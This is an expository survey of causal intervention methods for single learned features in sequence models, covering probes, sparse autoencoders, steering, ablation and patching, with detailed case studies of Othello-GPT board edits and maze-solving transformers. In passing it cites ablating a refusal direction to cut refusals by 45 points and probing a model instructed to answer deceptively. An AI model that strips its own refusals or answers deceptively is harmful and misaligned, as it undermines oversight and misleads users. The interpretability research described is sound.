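# Causal Tests of Single Learned Features in Sequence Models

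## What a learned feature is and how it is tested by intervention

A sequence model is a neural network that reads an ordered series of items, such as words, moves in a game or frames from a robot's camera, and produces an output that depends on the series so far. The most familiar kind is the language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the input and running the network again. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the network until its predictions are good. Because nobody writes down the rules the network follows, researchers have to work out afterwards what it computes between input and output.

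A feature is a property of the input, or of a planned output, that the network represents internally, such as the piece on a square, the next turn in a maze, or the topic of a paragraph. To test a feature, researchers change the representation of that one property while the network runs and observe the effect on the output. For instance, if a network trained on Othello games represents the board internally, flipping one square in that representation should change which moves the network predicts as legal.

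### Activations and the residual stream

As an input passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations depend on the input. A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, which is why researchers talk about directions.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each position in the sequence has its own running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel: the token's initial vector goes in first, and then each component reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Attention heads move information between positions. MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the vector at each position separately.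 Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the stream after attention has added its part. The plus signs are what make experiments easy. A researcher can add one more vector to the sum, and every later layer will read the result. They also make experiments hard to interpret, since information written early can persist through many layers and attention can copy it to other positions.

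### Three things that papers call a feature

The simplest learned feature is a direction from a labelled probe. The researcher collects activations h from many inputs, labels each input for the property (a black piece on this square, or none) and trains a small classifier, usually one that computes w·h + b and predicts that the property is present when the result is above zero. The weights w are the feature direction. A common shortcut is to skip the classifier and subtract the average activation on inputs without the property from the average on inputs with it. A powerful enough probe can learn to predict the labels even if the network does not encode the property, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a comparison with a probe trained on random labels.

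A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, much wider network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their encoder computes how active each entry of the dictionary is on an activation vector x:

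fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are learned encoder weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry i is one SAE feature. Its activation fᵢ(x) changes with the input, while its decoder direction dᵢ stays fixed. Training penalises both the squared error between x and x̂ and the total amount of activation, so most features are inactive most of the time. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The features are unlabelled, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most and guess what it represents.

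Finally, a feature can be a unit the network already has, such as a single neuron or a single channel of a convolutional network, which is a grid holding one number for each place in an image. Single neurons are a reasonable place to look inside an MLP, because the nonlinear step acts on each of them separately. No operation singles out the individual axes of the residual stream this way. Even in MLPs, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their SAE features simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled from their smallest dictionary, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

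Two of these objects can have the same label and still be different things. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) ran the same tests on an SAE feature and a difference-of-averages direction. Both were supposed to represent whether a language model knows the entity in a question, but they behaved differently.

### Readable does not mean used

A probe with high accuracy shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the information affects the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a very simple example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* In it, the activation has two coordinates that always hold the same number, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, even though changing that coordinate alone has no effect on the output.

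In real networks, too, what a probe can decode can differ from what affects the output, in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed answers even though probes recovered little about the count.

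Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared two rankings of SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. One ranked features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, the other by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of answers, and removing a larger set of 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. Probe-aligned features therefore had more effect than random ones, but alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features the model used to answer.

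Guo and colleagues found a still wider gap across four pairings of a language model with an SAE. They removed one feature at a time and tested predictions of whether the output would go up or down. The gradient, which is the local slope of the output along the edit, predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of the cases where the output changed. A probe did so in only 17–35%, which is worse than random guessing, but the scoring was a little harsh because the probe read only the last position and a prediction of no change counted as a miss.

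SAE features need the same check. Templeton and colleagues found one that was active on misspelled variable names in three programming languages, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. These activations show only that the feature responds to bugs, so to show that it influences the output, they had to set its value themselves. When they forced it high on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced it strongly negative on faulty code, the model printed the result the code would have given without the bug.

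### The edits

Steering in its plainest form takes an activation h and a feature direction d, and lets the network continue from

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

With an SAE feature the researcher can instead clamp the activation to a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the procedure, which they took from Templeton and colleagues. Encode x, keep the reconstruction error x − x̂, replace fᵢ(x) with c, decode, and add the error back. After cancelling terms this is just

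x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

so clamping is an addition whose size depends on how active the feature already was. The error term matters. Without it, the edit would also discard everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and any change in behaviour might come from that.

Zero ablation is clamping with c = 0:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

For a neuron or channel it means writing in a zero. For a probe direction it means subtracting the part of h that lies along d:

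h′ = h − (h·d) d / ‖d‖²

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned the removal of a readable property into a test of whether the model uses it. The method removes the property and checks whether performance on the main task drops. One subtraction may leave other readable traces, so the method repeatedly fits a new probe and subtracts again. Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary activation value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard the dataset average as a slightly more principled replacement.

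Patching uses a value the network itself produced on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Run it on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. Run it again on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one, and see how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. The choice of the other prompt decides what the experiment is about. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model keeps track of the language, and leave the landmark alone. To patch a single feature, with d of length 1 and h* the activation from the other run, the formula is

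h′ = h + ((h* − h)·d) d

These formulas don't specify the layer or the position, and researchers choose them differently. Guo and colleagues steer at the last position only but ablate at every position after the first. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp on every token. This choice can affect the result more than the choice of feature does. After an edit at one layer, later layers can write the information back into the stream, and attention can copy it from an unedited position. Editing every layer and position prevents both, so it is a much stronger intervention. Che and Li measured the difference using a direction for refusal, the tendency to decline a request. Setting the direction's component to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points over 100 prompts, while removing it at all layers and positions lowered them by 45. Both experiments ablate the refusal direction,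 so their results are hard to interpret without knowing which layers and positions were edited.

### Needed and enough

Ablation removes a feature to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour. If the behaviour disappears, the feature was necessary on those inputs. Steering adds a feature to test whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that another feature might compensate for the ablated one on different inputs, and that the vector added in steering may bypass the computation that would normally have created the feature.

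The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. Suppose component C turns on when either A or B is on. Removing A from a working input changes nothing because B keeps C on, but supplying A to a broken input turns C on. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary. If C instead requires both A and B, removing A turns C off, but supplying A alone does not turn it on.

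In trained networks, the "or" arrangement is called redundancy. Several features or layers carry the same information, so removing one has little effect. In some language models, disabling an attention head causes backup heads to perform its function, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. *Many Are My Names* (2026), an SAE study of the personas that language models adopt, reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers already knew was tied to it.

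Che and Li measured the disagreement. They paired questions about entities a model knows with questions about entities it does not know, which it more often declines to answer. At a single token, they copied the value of one known-versus-unknown direction from one question to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the "unknown" value in a question about a known entity reproduced 0.89 of the natural difference in declining, but removing it from a question about an unknown entity eliminated only 0.07. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding figures were 0.27 and 0.61. A researcher who only steered Llama would conclude that they had found the mechanism, while one who only ablated the direction would reject it. Che and Li suspect that the 0.07 is too low because later components compensate for the removal.

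Sufficiency also depends on the size of the intervention. In the same study, an SAE feature for unknown entities raised the rate of declining to answer by 12 points when Che and Li set it, at one token, above any value they had seen on unedited inputs. Setting it near the top of its natural range added 1.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Steering work often uses large interventions, which show that pushing activations along a direction can change the output but are much weaker evidence that the network uses the direction that way on unedited inputs.

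### What a sound test reports

A change in the output after an edit is therefore weak evidence by itself. The test also needs an unedited baseline, a random-direction control, a prediction made in advance, and a check for damage to the model's other behavior.

The baseline is the same network on the same inputs with no edit. A random control cannot replace it, because a random edit can also change the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the events in generated stories, steering with a random vector lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 points compared with no steering. The probe's direction still moved that measure 23.7 points up and 17.8 points down relative to the random vector, so the finding holds, but the size of the effect depends on whether it is compared with the random vector or with no steering.

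A random-direction control repeats the edit with a random vector of equal length, to rule out that any edit of that size would have the same effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five such vectors, drawn from a Gaussian distribution and rescaled to the length of the real one. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), for example, the real directions produced an average gain of 0.124 in the target behaviour, while the random ones produced 0.001. Gains also stayed near zero in two more demanding controls, one using directions built from shuffled labels and the other using directions scaled to disturb unrelated prompts equally.

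Still, beating a random vector is a low bar, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that the cosines between 320 random vectors and the real steering direction in the model Qwen3-14B had a standard deviation of 0.014. Beating such vectors shows that the direction matters, but not which concept is responsible. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives an example from a Qwen model, where a vector meant to carry one task had an effect of 0.544, against 0.175 for a random vector, but three structured comparison vectors of the same length had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. In Llama, the target vector reached 0.824 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085, so the same method was specific in Llama but not in the Qwen model.

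Vectors of equal length can still differ in their effect, because networks are more sensitive along some directions than others. Luo and colleagues scale each vector until it shifts the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, rather than matching lengths.

Researchers should state their prediction before making the edit. Board games are convenient because the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. Predictions about language are usually less precise, but they can at least specify whether a score should rise or fall. Luo and colleagues fixed their criteria in advance for a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The vector changed their score by +4.23, and its exact negative changed it by −3.90, the opposite sign, as expected. The vector's average effect was larger than that of the random directions, but it did not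 meet the full set of criteria. If they had chosen the criteria afterwards, they could easily have missed this failure.

Tiwari and colleagues checked for damage by confirming that every output after their ablations was still a valid "True" or "False", so the flipped answers were not incoherent output. This is a minimal check, because a model can give well-formed answers and still have lost many other abilities. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets a stricter standard with two measures: completeness, the degree to which the edit changed the target property, and selectivity, the degree to which it left other properties alone. It measures both with separate probes that were not used to make the edit.

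### The isolation assumption

The isolation assumption is that changing one feature changes only what that feature represents, and that nothing else in the network carries the same information.

Calling a feature "single" assumes several conditions that can fail separately, and the failures distort different experiments. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering an SAE feature also changes activity along the directions of its close neighbours in the dictionary. If those neighbours also promote the target behaviour, less steering is needed to produce it, and the feature's own effect is overestimated. Ablation can underestimate a feature's effect when the network has a redundant copy elsewhere, because the copy maintains the behaviour and the ablated feature appears unused.

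## Othello: changing one square of a model's internal board

Much of the work on board games uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly give the state of the board.

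In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves, without telling it the rules, the layout of the board or which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation does not explain this, because a copy trained on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had not seen.

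The network could predict legal moves by tracking the board or by picking up other regularities in the move lists. To test this, Li and colleagues left the move list alone, changed one square in the activations and looked at the next-move predictions. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the N most probable predictions and counted one error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. As a baseline, they scored the unedited network's predictions against the edited board, which gives the same result as an edit with no effect.

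### One edit on a small board

In an example on a 4×4 board with columns A–D and rows 1–4, black holds C2 and B3, white holds B2 and C3, and black moves next. From black's side, B2 is "yours", meaning the opponent's. The edit adds a vector for "B2 is mine" to the network's activations and changes no other square. If the network uses the board encoded in its activations to choose moves, it should now play as if black also held B2.

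| Move | Legal before | Legal after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | yes | no | B2 was the only disc it could trap |
| B1 | yes | no | B2 was the only disc it could trap |
| C4 | yes | yes | it traps C3 against C2 |
| D3 | yes | yes | it traps C3 against B3 |
| D4 | no | yes | it now traps C3 against B2 |

Because Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, it spreads its probability about evenly over the moves it predicts as legal. In this example, it gives about 25% to each of four moves before the edit and 33% to each of three after it. If the edit did nothing, the top three predictions would still come from the original four moves. They would leave out D4 and include A2, B1 or both, for a score of 2 or 4 errors, compared with 0 for a successful edit.

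D4 is the most informative move in the table. An edit that merely scrambled the information about B2 could make A2 and B1 disappear, but D4 becomes legal only if black has a disc on B2.

No legal game leads to this edited board, because a board has four discs only at the start of a game, when there are two of each colour. Li and colleagues built a separate test set of 1,000 unreachable boards. The network cannot predict the legal moves on these boards by recalling a similar position from training.

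### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues first looked for the board with linear probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20%. Non-linear probes, which are small two-layer networks, got it down to 1.7%. A non-linear probe does not supply one fixed feature direction, so they changed the activations x by gradient descent until the probe read the board they wanted:

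x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss on the edited board and α sets the step size. They made this edit at the last position in the sequence, from layer 4 onwards. Average errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. They also edited each square of a board in turn and recorded how much each edit lowered the probability of the top move. The large drops came from editing the squares that made the move legal, and editing the other squares almost always had less effect.

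The gradient method computes a different change for every input, which makes it hard to say what the feature is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced it with one vector per square and state. They only had to relabel each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. The best linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% under the old labels.

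A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. The disc is black exactly when s·t = +1. Suppose the network stores s along one direction and t along another. A linear probe can then compute a·s + b·t + k for any numbers a, b and k. To detect black discs, this sum must be positive when s and t agree and negative when they differ. The two cases where they agree require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these gives k > 0. The two cases where they differ similarly give k < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a non-linear probe can compute s·t.

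The linear probe's 75% accuracy is not evidence that the network computed anything about flips. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on a summary of who placed each disc, without simulating the flips. These classifiers reached 80% accuracy for black, white or empty, compared with 74% for the linear probe. With the mine-or-yours labels, classifiers using the same summary reached 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, so the activations do contain the effect of the flips in this form.

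Nanda and colleagues edited a square by adding a multiple of the relevant probe direction to the residual stream. The results below are from 1,000 test cases each.

| Edit | Errors without edit | Gradient edit | Adding one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained new linear probes and also reported near-perfect edits.

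Nanda and colleagues found another direction that represents whether the latest move flipped a disc. Subtracting it for one such disc should make the network treat the disc as unflipped. Errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, so 29% of the baseline errors remained, compared with 4% when they flipped a disc through the board directions. The network apparently uses the "flipped" direction, but editing it is much less effective than editing the board directions.

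### One square, but every layer

In these experiments "adding one vector" means adding a vector for one square at every layer. Each layer has its own probe, so the network receives a series of related vectors. The residual stream carries each addition forward, and by layer l the edits have contributed

α(p₀ + p₁ + … + pₗ)

on top of whatever the layers do in response. Probes from different layers point in similar directions, so the contributions mostly reinforce one another.

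Editing only a few layers did not work. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers still use information written before the edit, or that the network repairs its computation afterwards. Li and colleagues had seen such a repair when they flipped the disc on C4 at one layer and the next layer changed it back. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped correcting it.

This still tests a single feature because only one property of the board changes. The score also reflects side effects, since it counts every predicted move and an edit that disturbed other squares would usually produce extra errors. Both papers compare the edit with no edit rather than with a random vector, but I would not expect adding a random vector to produce the exact set of legal moves for a new board.

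Because the test edits the square at every layer, it cannot show which layer's version of the board determines the move. It also provides little evidence about how the network would behave if the board were wrong at only one layer.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked for redundancy within one layer. They removed a square's probe directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three states. So that layer has no second copy of the board that a linear probe can read. The copies that make a one-layer edit fail are more likely to be at other layers or earlier positions.

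### Directions borrowed from another game

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, give a reason for caution in concluding from a successful edit that the probe has found the network's own direction. They trained transformers of the same size on mixtures of two games that share a board but differ in their rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. Chawla and colleagues trained separate probes for each game, then used the standard Othello probes to edit boards in the variant.

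The borrowed directions worked nearly as well as the matching ones. This is unsurprising for NoMidFlip, where the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. For DelFlank, the edits succeeded even though the similarity was only about 0.67. At that similarity, a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.67 along the matching direction and 0.74 perpendicular to it, so the perpendicular part accounts for more than half of its squared length.

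Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network shares one board representation between the games. The data fit that conclusion, but the strength of the edit may explain part of the result. They added the vectors at all eight layers, which they note may over-intervene. A strong enough edit could succeed with only two thirds of it in the right direction, provided the rest does little harm. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a shared representation than for any exact direction.

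Their experiments on which game the network is playing edited smaller parts of the network. Many openings are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip. On these, adding a "NoMidFlip" vector at layer 5 alone shifted the predictions towards that game's legal moves, while adding it at earlier or later layers had little effect. They then steered a small group of components in layers 4 and 5. Among moves legal in only one of the games, standard Othello's share of the probability went from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered towards it and to 0.01 when they steered away. Steering a different attention head in layer 5, with its own learned direction, left the share at its baseline. Editing one layer at a time also showed that the effective layers depend on the mixture of games. In the mixture with DelFlank, they were layers 2 and 3, and layer 5 did almost nothing.

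### Changing several squares at once

If each square really has its own direction, edits to different squares should add up. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested this with ordinary linear probes and with a new kind that builds the board from shared parts. An ordinary probe learns 192 unrelated directions, one for each of 64 squares in three states. The tensor-product probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state. It maps the activations to a matrix B and scores each combination as

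score(square, state) = rᵀ B f

To change a square from yours to mine, the researchers add r(f_mine − f_yours)ᵀ to B and translate the change back into the residual stream. To change several squares, they add the corresponding terms together. Both kinds of probe gave close to zero errors on 1,000 held-out positions, even with several edits combined. But the conditions were generous, because Lee and colleagues edited every layer at the last position and tried a range of strengths for every test case.

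The new probe reached 99% accuracy with square vectors of only 52 dimensions. Sixty-four vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 52 dimensions, so in this description some square vectors overlap, and editing one square slightly changes the scores of others. The edits still succeed, presumably because these changes are too small to alter which moves the network predicts. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself builds its board this way.

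They also point out that adding the same vector to all three of a square's directions leaves an ordinary probe's predictions unchanged but changes the vector that a researcher would add to the activations. Probe accuracy alone therefore does not determine which vector to use for steering, which is another reason to interpret the 0.67 from MetaOthello cautiously.

### SAE features and single neurons

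Probes find squares because researchers train them on labels for each square. SAEs are trained without labels, and the early results on Othello were poor. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, earlier researchers looked for single SAE features that identified one square's state with few false alarms and few misses, and found them for only 33 of the 192 square states.

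In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of the best single feature for each occupied-square state, averaged over those states. The best SAE scored 0.52, while linear probes scored 0.99. Board reconstruction can use many features, provided each is right at least 95% of the time when it signals a given disc. On that measure the best SAE scored 0.95, and the probes again scored 0.99.

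The two scores are compatible if a typical feature responds to a configuration of several discs. When such a feature activates, it is reliable evidence for each disc in the configuration, but it does not activate when the same disc appears in a different arrangement. The dictionary would then contain most of the board, although no single feature would represent "B2 is mine". Clamping one feature would change part of a pattern, so a clean edit of one square would probably require changing several features at once. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, found that features apparently related to whether a disc can still be flipped varied with the SAE's random seed. Neither study edited the features to see whether predictions changed. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compare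 probes and SAEs for board edits in a chess model.

Single neurons have a clearer role mostly in a later step, where the network turns the board into legal moves. Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to predict each MLP neuron's activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule requires three squares in a line to be empty, yours and mine, in that order. On the small board above, a neuron for "D4 empty, C3 yours, B2 mine" would become active after the edit and promote D4.

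To test these rules, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make the same move legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern applied (targets) with positions where only the other did (controls). The move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34.4% of target positions and 7.9% of controls, and more than 99% in 7.7% of targets and 0.76% of controls. These figures exclude the 12 squares around the centre, where the effect was less specific. The neurons clearly contribute to the patterns their rules describe, but other parts of the network must also support the move, because it kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of target positions.

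### Legal moves before the board is complete

Late in the game, the network may not need the whole board to predict legal moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final output step to each layer and found the earliest one that gave the correct legal moves. From around move 30, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that make the moves legal, to be read correctly.

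The network could plausibly be using a shortcut here. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so it could do well by combining "empty" with a few facts about the surrounding discs. The probes also become less accurate in late positions. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network makes little use of its internal board because a shortcut is available, or uses a shortcut because its internal board is inaccurate. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability assigned to illegal moves also rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

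Yet board edits still work in this part of the game. On 1,000 positions after move 30, they reduced average errors from 1.988 to 0.112. One explanation is that the network has several routes to a legal move and the board is one of them. Another is that early layers produce a rough prediction, which later layers correct using the board. The edits cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a strong push at every layer could override a shortcut that normally decides the move. They show that the board representation is sufficient to change late moves, but not that it is necessary for choosing them. Removing the board directions in late positions would test necessity more directly. Cao and colleagues have also found directions that separate legal from illegal moves, but they leave for future work whether editing activations can push the network towards an illegal move.

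## Mazes: adding and removing one connection

An Othello edit changes a square from one state to another, so it adds and removes information at the same time. In a maze, two neighbouring cells either have an opening between them or don't, so researchers can test adding and removing separately. They can add a connection missing from the input, or remove one that the input contains, and see whether the network's route changes accordingly.

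Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran both tests in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Their mazes are grids of up to 7×7 cells. The input starts with a list of connections in random order. Each entry is a cell, a linking token, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The start and target cells come next, and the network must then write out the shortest path, cell by cell. Each cell has its own token, such as (1,2), but nothing in the vocabulary shows which cells are neighbours. The training mazes contain no loops, so only one route connects any two cells.

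The study compares two transformers, called Stan and Terry. Both have six layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and about 19 million parameters, but they encode token order differently. Stan learns a vector for each position in the input and adds it to the embedding of the token there. Terry uses rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that attention depends on how far apart two tokens are. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

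### From the list to the semicolon

Three of Stan's eight first-layer attention heads, and all four of Terry's, attend from each semicolon to the tokens one and three places earlier. These tokens are the two cells of the connection that the semicolon ends. After this layer, the vector at the semicolon contains information about both cells.

Stan's heads divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard, where neighbours always have opposite colours. One head attends mainly to cells of one colour and another to cells of the other colour, while a third splits its attention or stands in for the second. The result therefore depends little on which of the two cells comes first in the list. Together, the three heads write

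e = Σₕ Σ_c aₕ,c Wₕ t_c

where c runs over the two cells, t_c is the token vector of cell c, aₕ,c is how much head h attends to it, and Wₕ is the matrix that head h applies to what it copies. Terry's heads show a much less regular division.

### One feature in Terry, two in Stan

To find the features that represent connections, Spies and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 entries on each network's residual stream after the first layer. They first looked for features whose activations differed between mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for only some connections, partly because adding a connection can change the route, which changes other features too.

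They then trained a decision tree for each connection to predict from the SAE features at a semicolon whether the connection was present. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, such as whether feature 250 is above some threshold. They trained each tree on 10,000 examples, half of them with the connection.

In Terry, one feature was almost always enough to represent a connection. Feature 250, for instance, represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, the trees used one feature specific to the connection and a generic one, feature 1422, which appeared in the trees for every connection. A second SAE trained on Stan produced the same two-feature code. Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan does not fully separate the maze from the positions of the tokens. But they analysed only one network of each type in this way, so the difference could have another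 cause.

The SAE features are consistent with what the attention heads write. When Spies and colleagues replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection, the connection's SAE feature changed. In Stan, the affected features were mostly those for the cells that the head attends to. They also directly compared the SAE directions with the vector e. For Stan, the match was close, but only after they subtracted 0.6 times the generic direction from the connection's direction, and they chose 0.6 because it gave the best match.

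### Switching a connection on and off

A 2×2 maze is enough to show how the test works. Suppose it has three connections: (0,0)–(1,0), (1,0)–(1,1) and (1,1)–(0,1). The path from (0,0) to (0,1) has to go through all four cells. With a connection between (0,0) and (0,1), it would go straight across. To add this connection, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the original list and encode the activations after the first layer with the SAE.
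2. At every semicolon, set the feature for (0,0)–(0,1) to the highest value it reached in a small sample of mazes.
3. Decode the result, put it back into the network and let the network write its path.
4. Check whether the path fits the maze with the extra connection.

When adding a connection, the edit covers every semicolon because a connection that is not in the list has no semicolon of its own. Removing a connection means setting its feature to zero. The choice of semicolons makes little difference here, since the feature is almost always exactly zero except at the connection's own semicolon. As a baseline, Spies and colleagues inserted the SAE's reconstruction without changing any feature, and the network behaved as before.

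The removal test needs a different starting maze, because in a maze without loops, removing a connection on the route leaves no route at all. The list therefore includes an extra connection, and switching off its feature should make the network return to the longer path. In the 2×2 example, the list would have four connections, and the edit should change the path from straight across to all the way round.

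Spies and colleagues ran 200 examples for each connection and scored only those the network had solved before the edit. In Terry, adding a connection worked more often than removing one, but the paper charts the success rates and gives no overall figure. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked.

Stan's failure on removals is not evidence about its features, because the additional connection makes the list longer than any that Stan saw in training, and Stan cannot solve such mazes even without an edit. The scoring excludes mazes that the network failed to solve before the edit, so Stan may have had few or no valid removal tests. The length limit also affects Stan's attention heads. Up to about token 100, they attend one and three places back from each semicolon, but after that they attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection.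 A 5×5 maze without loops, most of which Stan would have seen as a full grid in training, has 24 connections and takes up 96 tokens.

The 35% is the study's other main finding. Stan fails when the extra connection is in the list, but can sometimes use the same connection when the researchers switch on its feature, because the edit does not lengthen the input. At least some of Stan's route-finding therefore works with more connections than Stan can read from text. The study reports no random-direction control for these edits, but as in Othello, a random edit is unlikely to produce such a specific result.

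### How strong is the asymmetry?

Without Stan's removals, the only evidence that adding a connection works better than removing one comes from Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection is present than on the absence of such signs. This is plausible for mazes, because the input lists only the openings, not the walls.

The two edits differ greatly in size. In a full 5×5 maze, adding a connection sets its feature to the maximum at 24 semicolons, while removing one effectively changes the feature at a single semicolon. Adding the feature at only one semicolon would make the comparison fairer.

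Removal also leaves the names of the two cells next to each other in the list. Later layers could read them again and restore the connection, which would be a case of redundancy. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how early a network can copy information from its original tokens to other positions. The researchers zeroed the activations of all past direction tokens in a spatial-planning model, at the input to one layer at a time. On simple back-and-forth routes, the model got 65% right when they did this at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2, so by layer 2 it no longer needed the original tokens. If Terry copies connections similarly, an edit at the semicolons could miss some of the copies.

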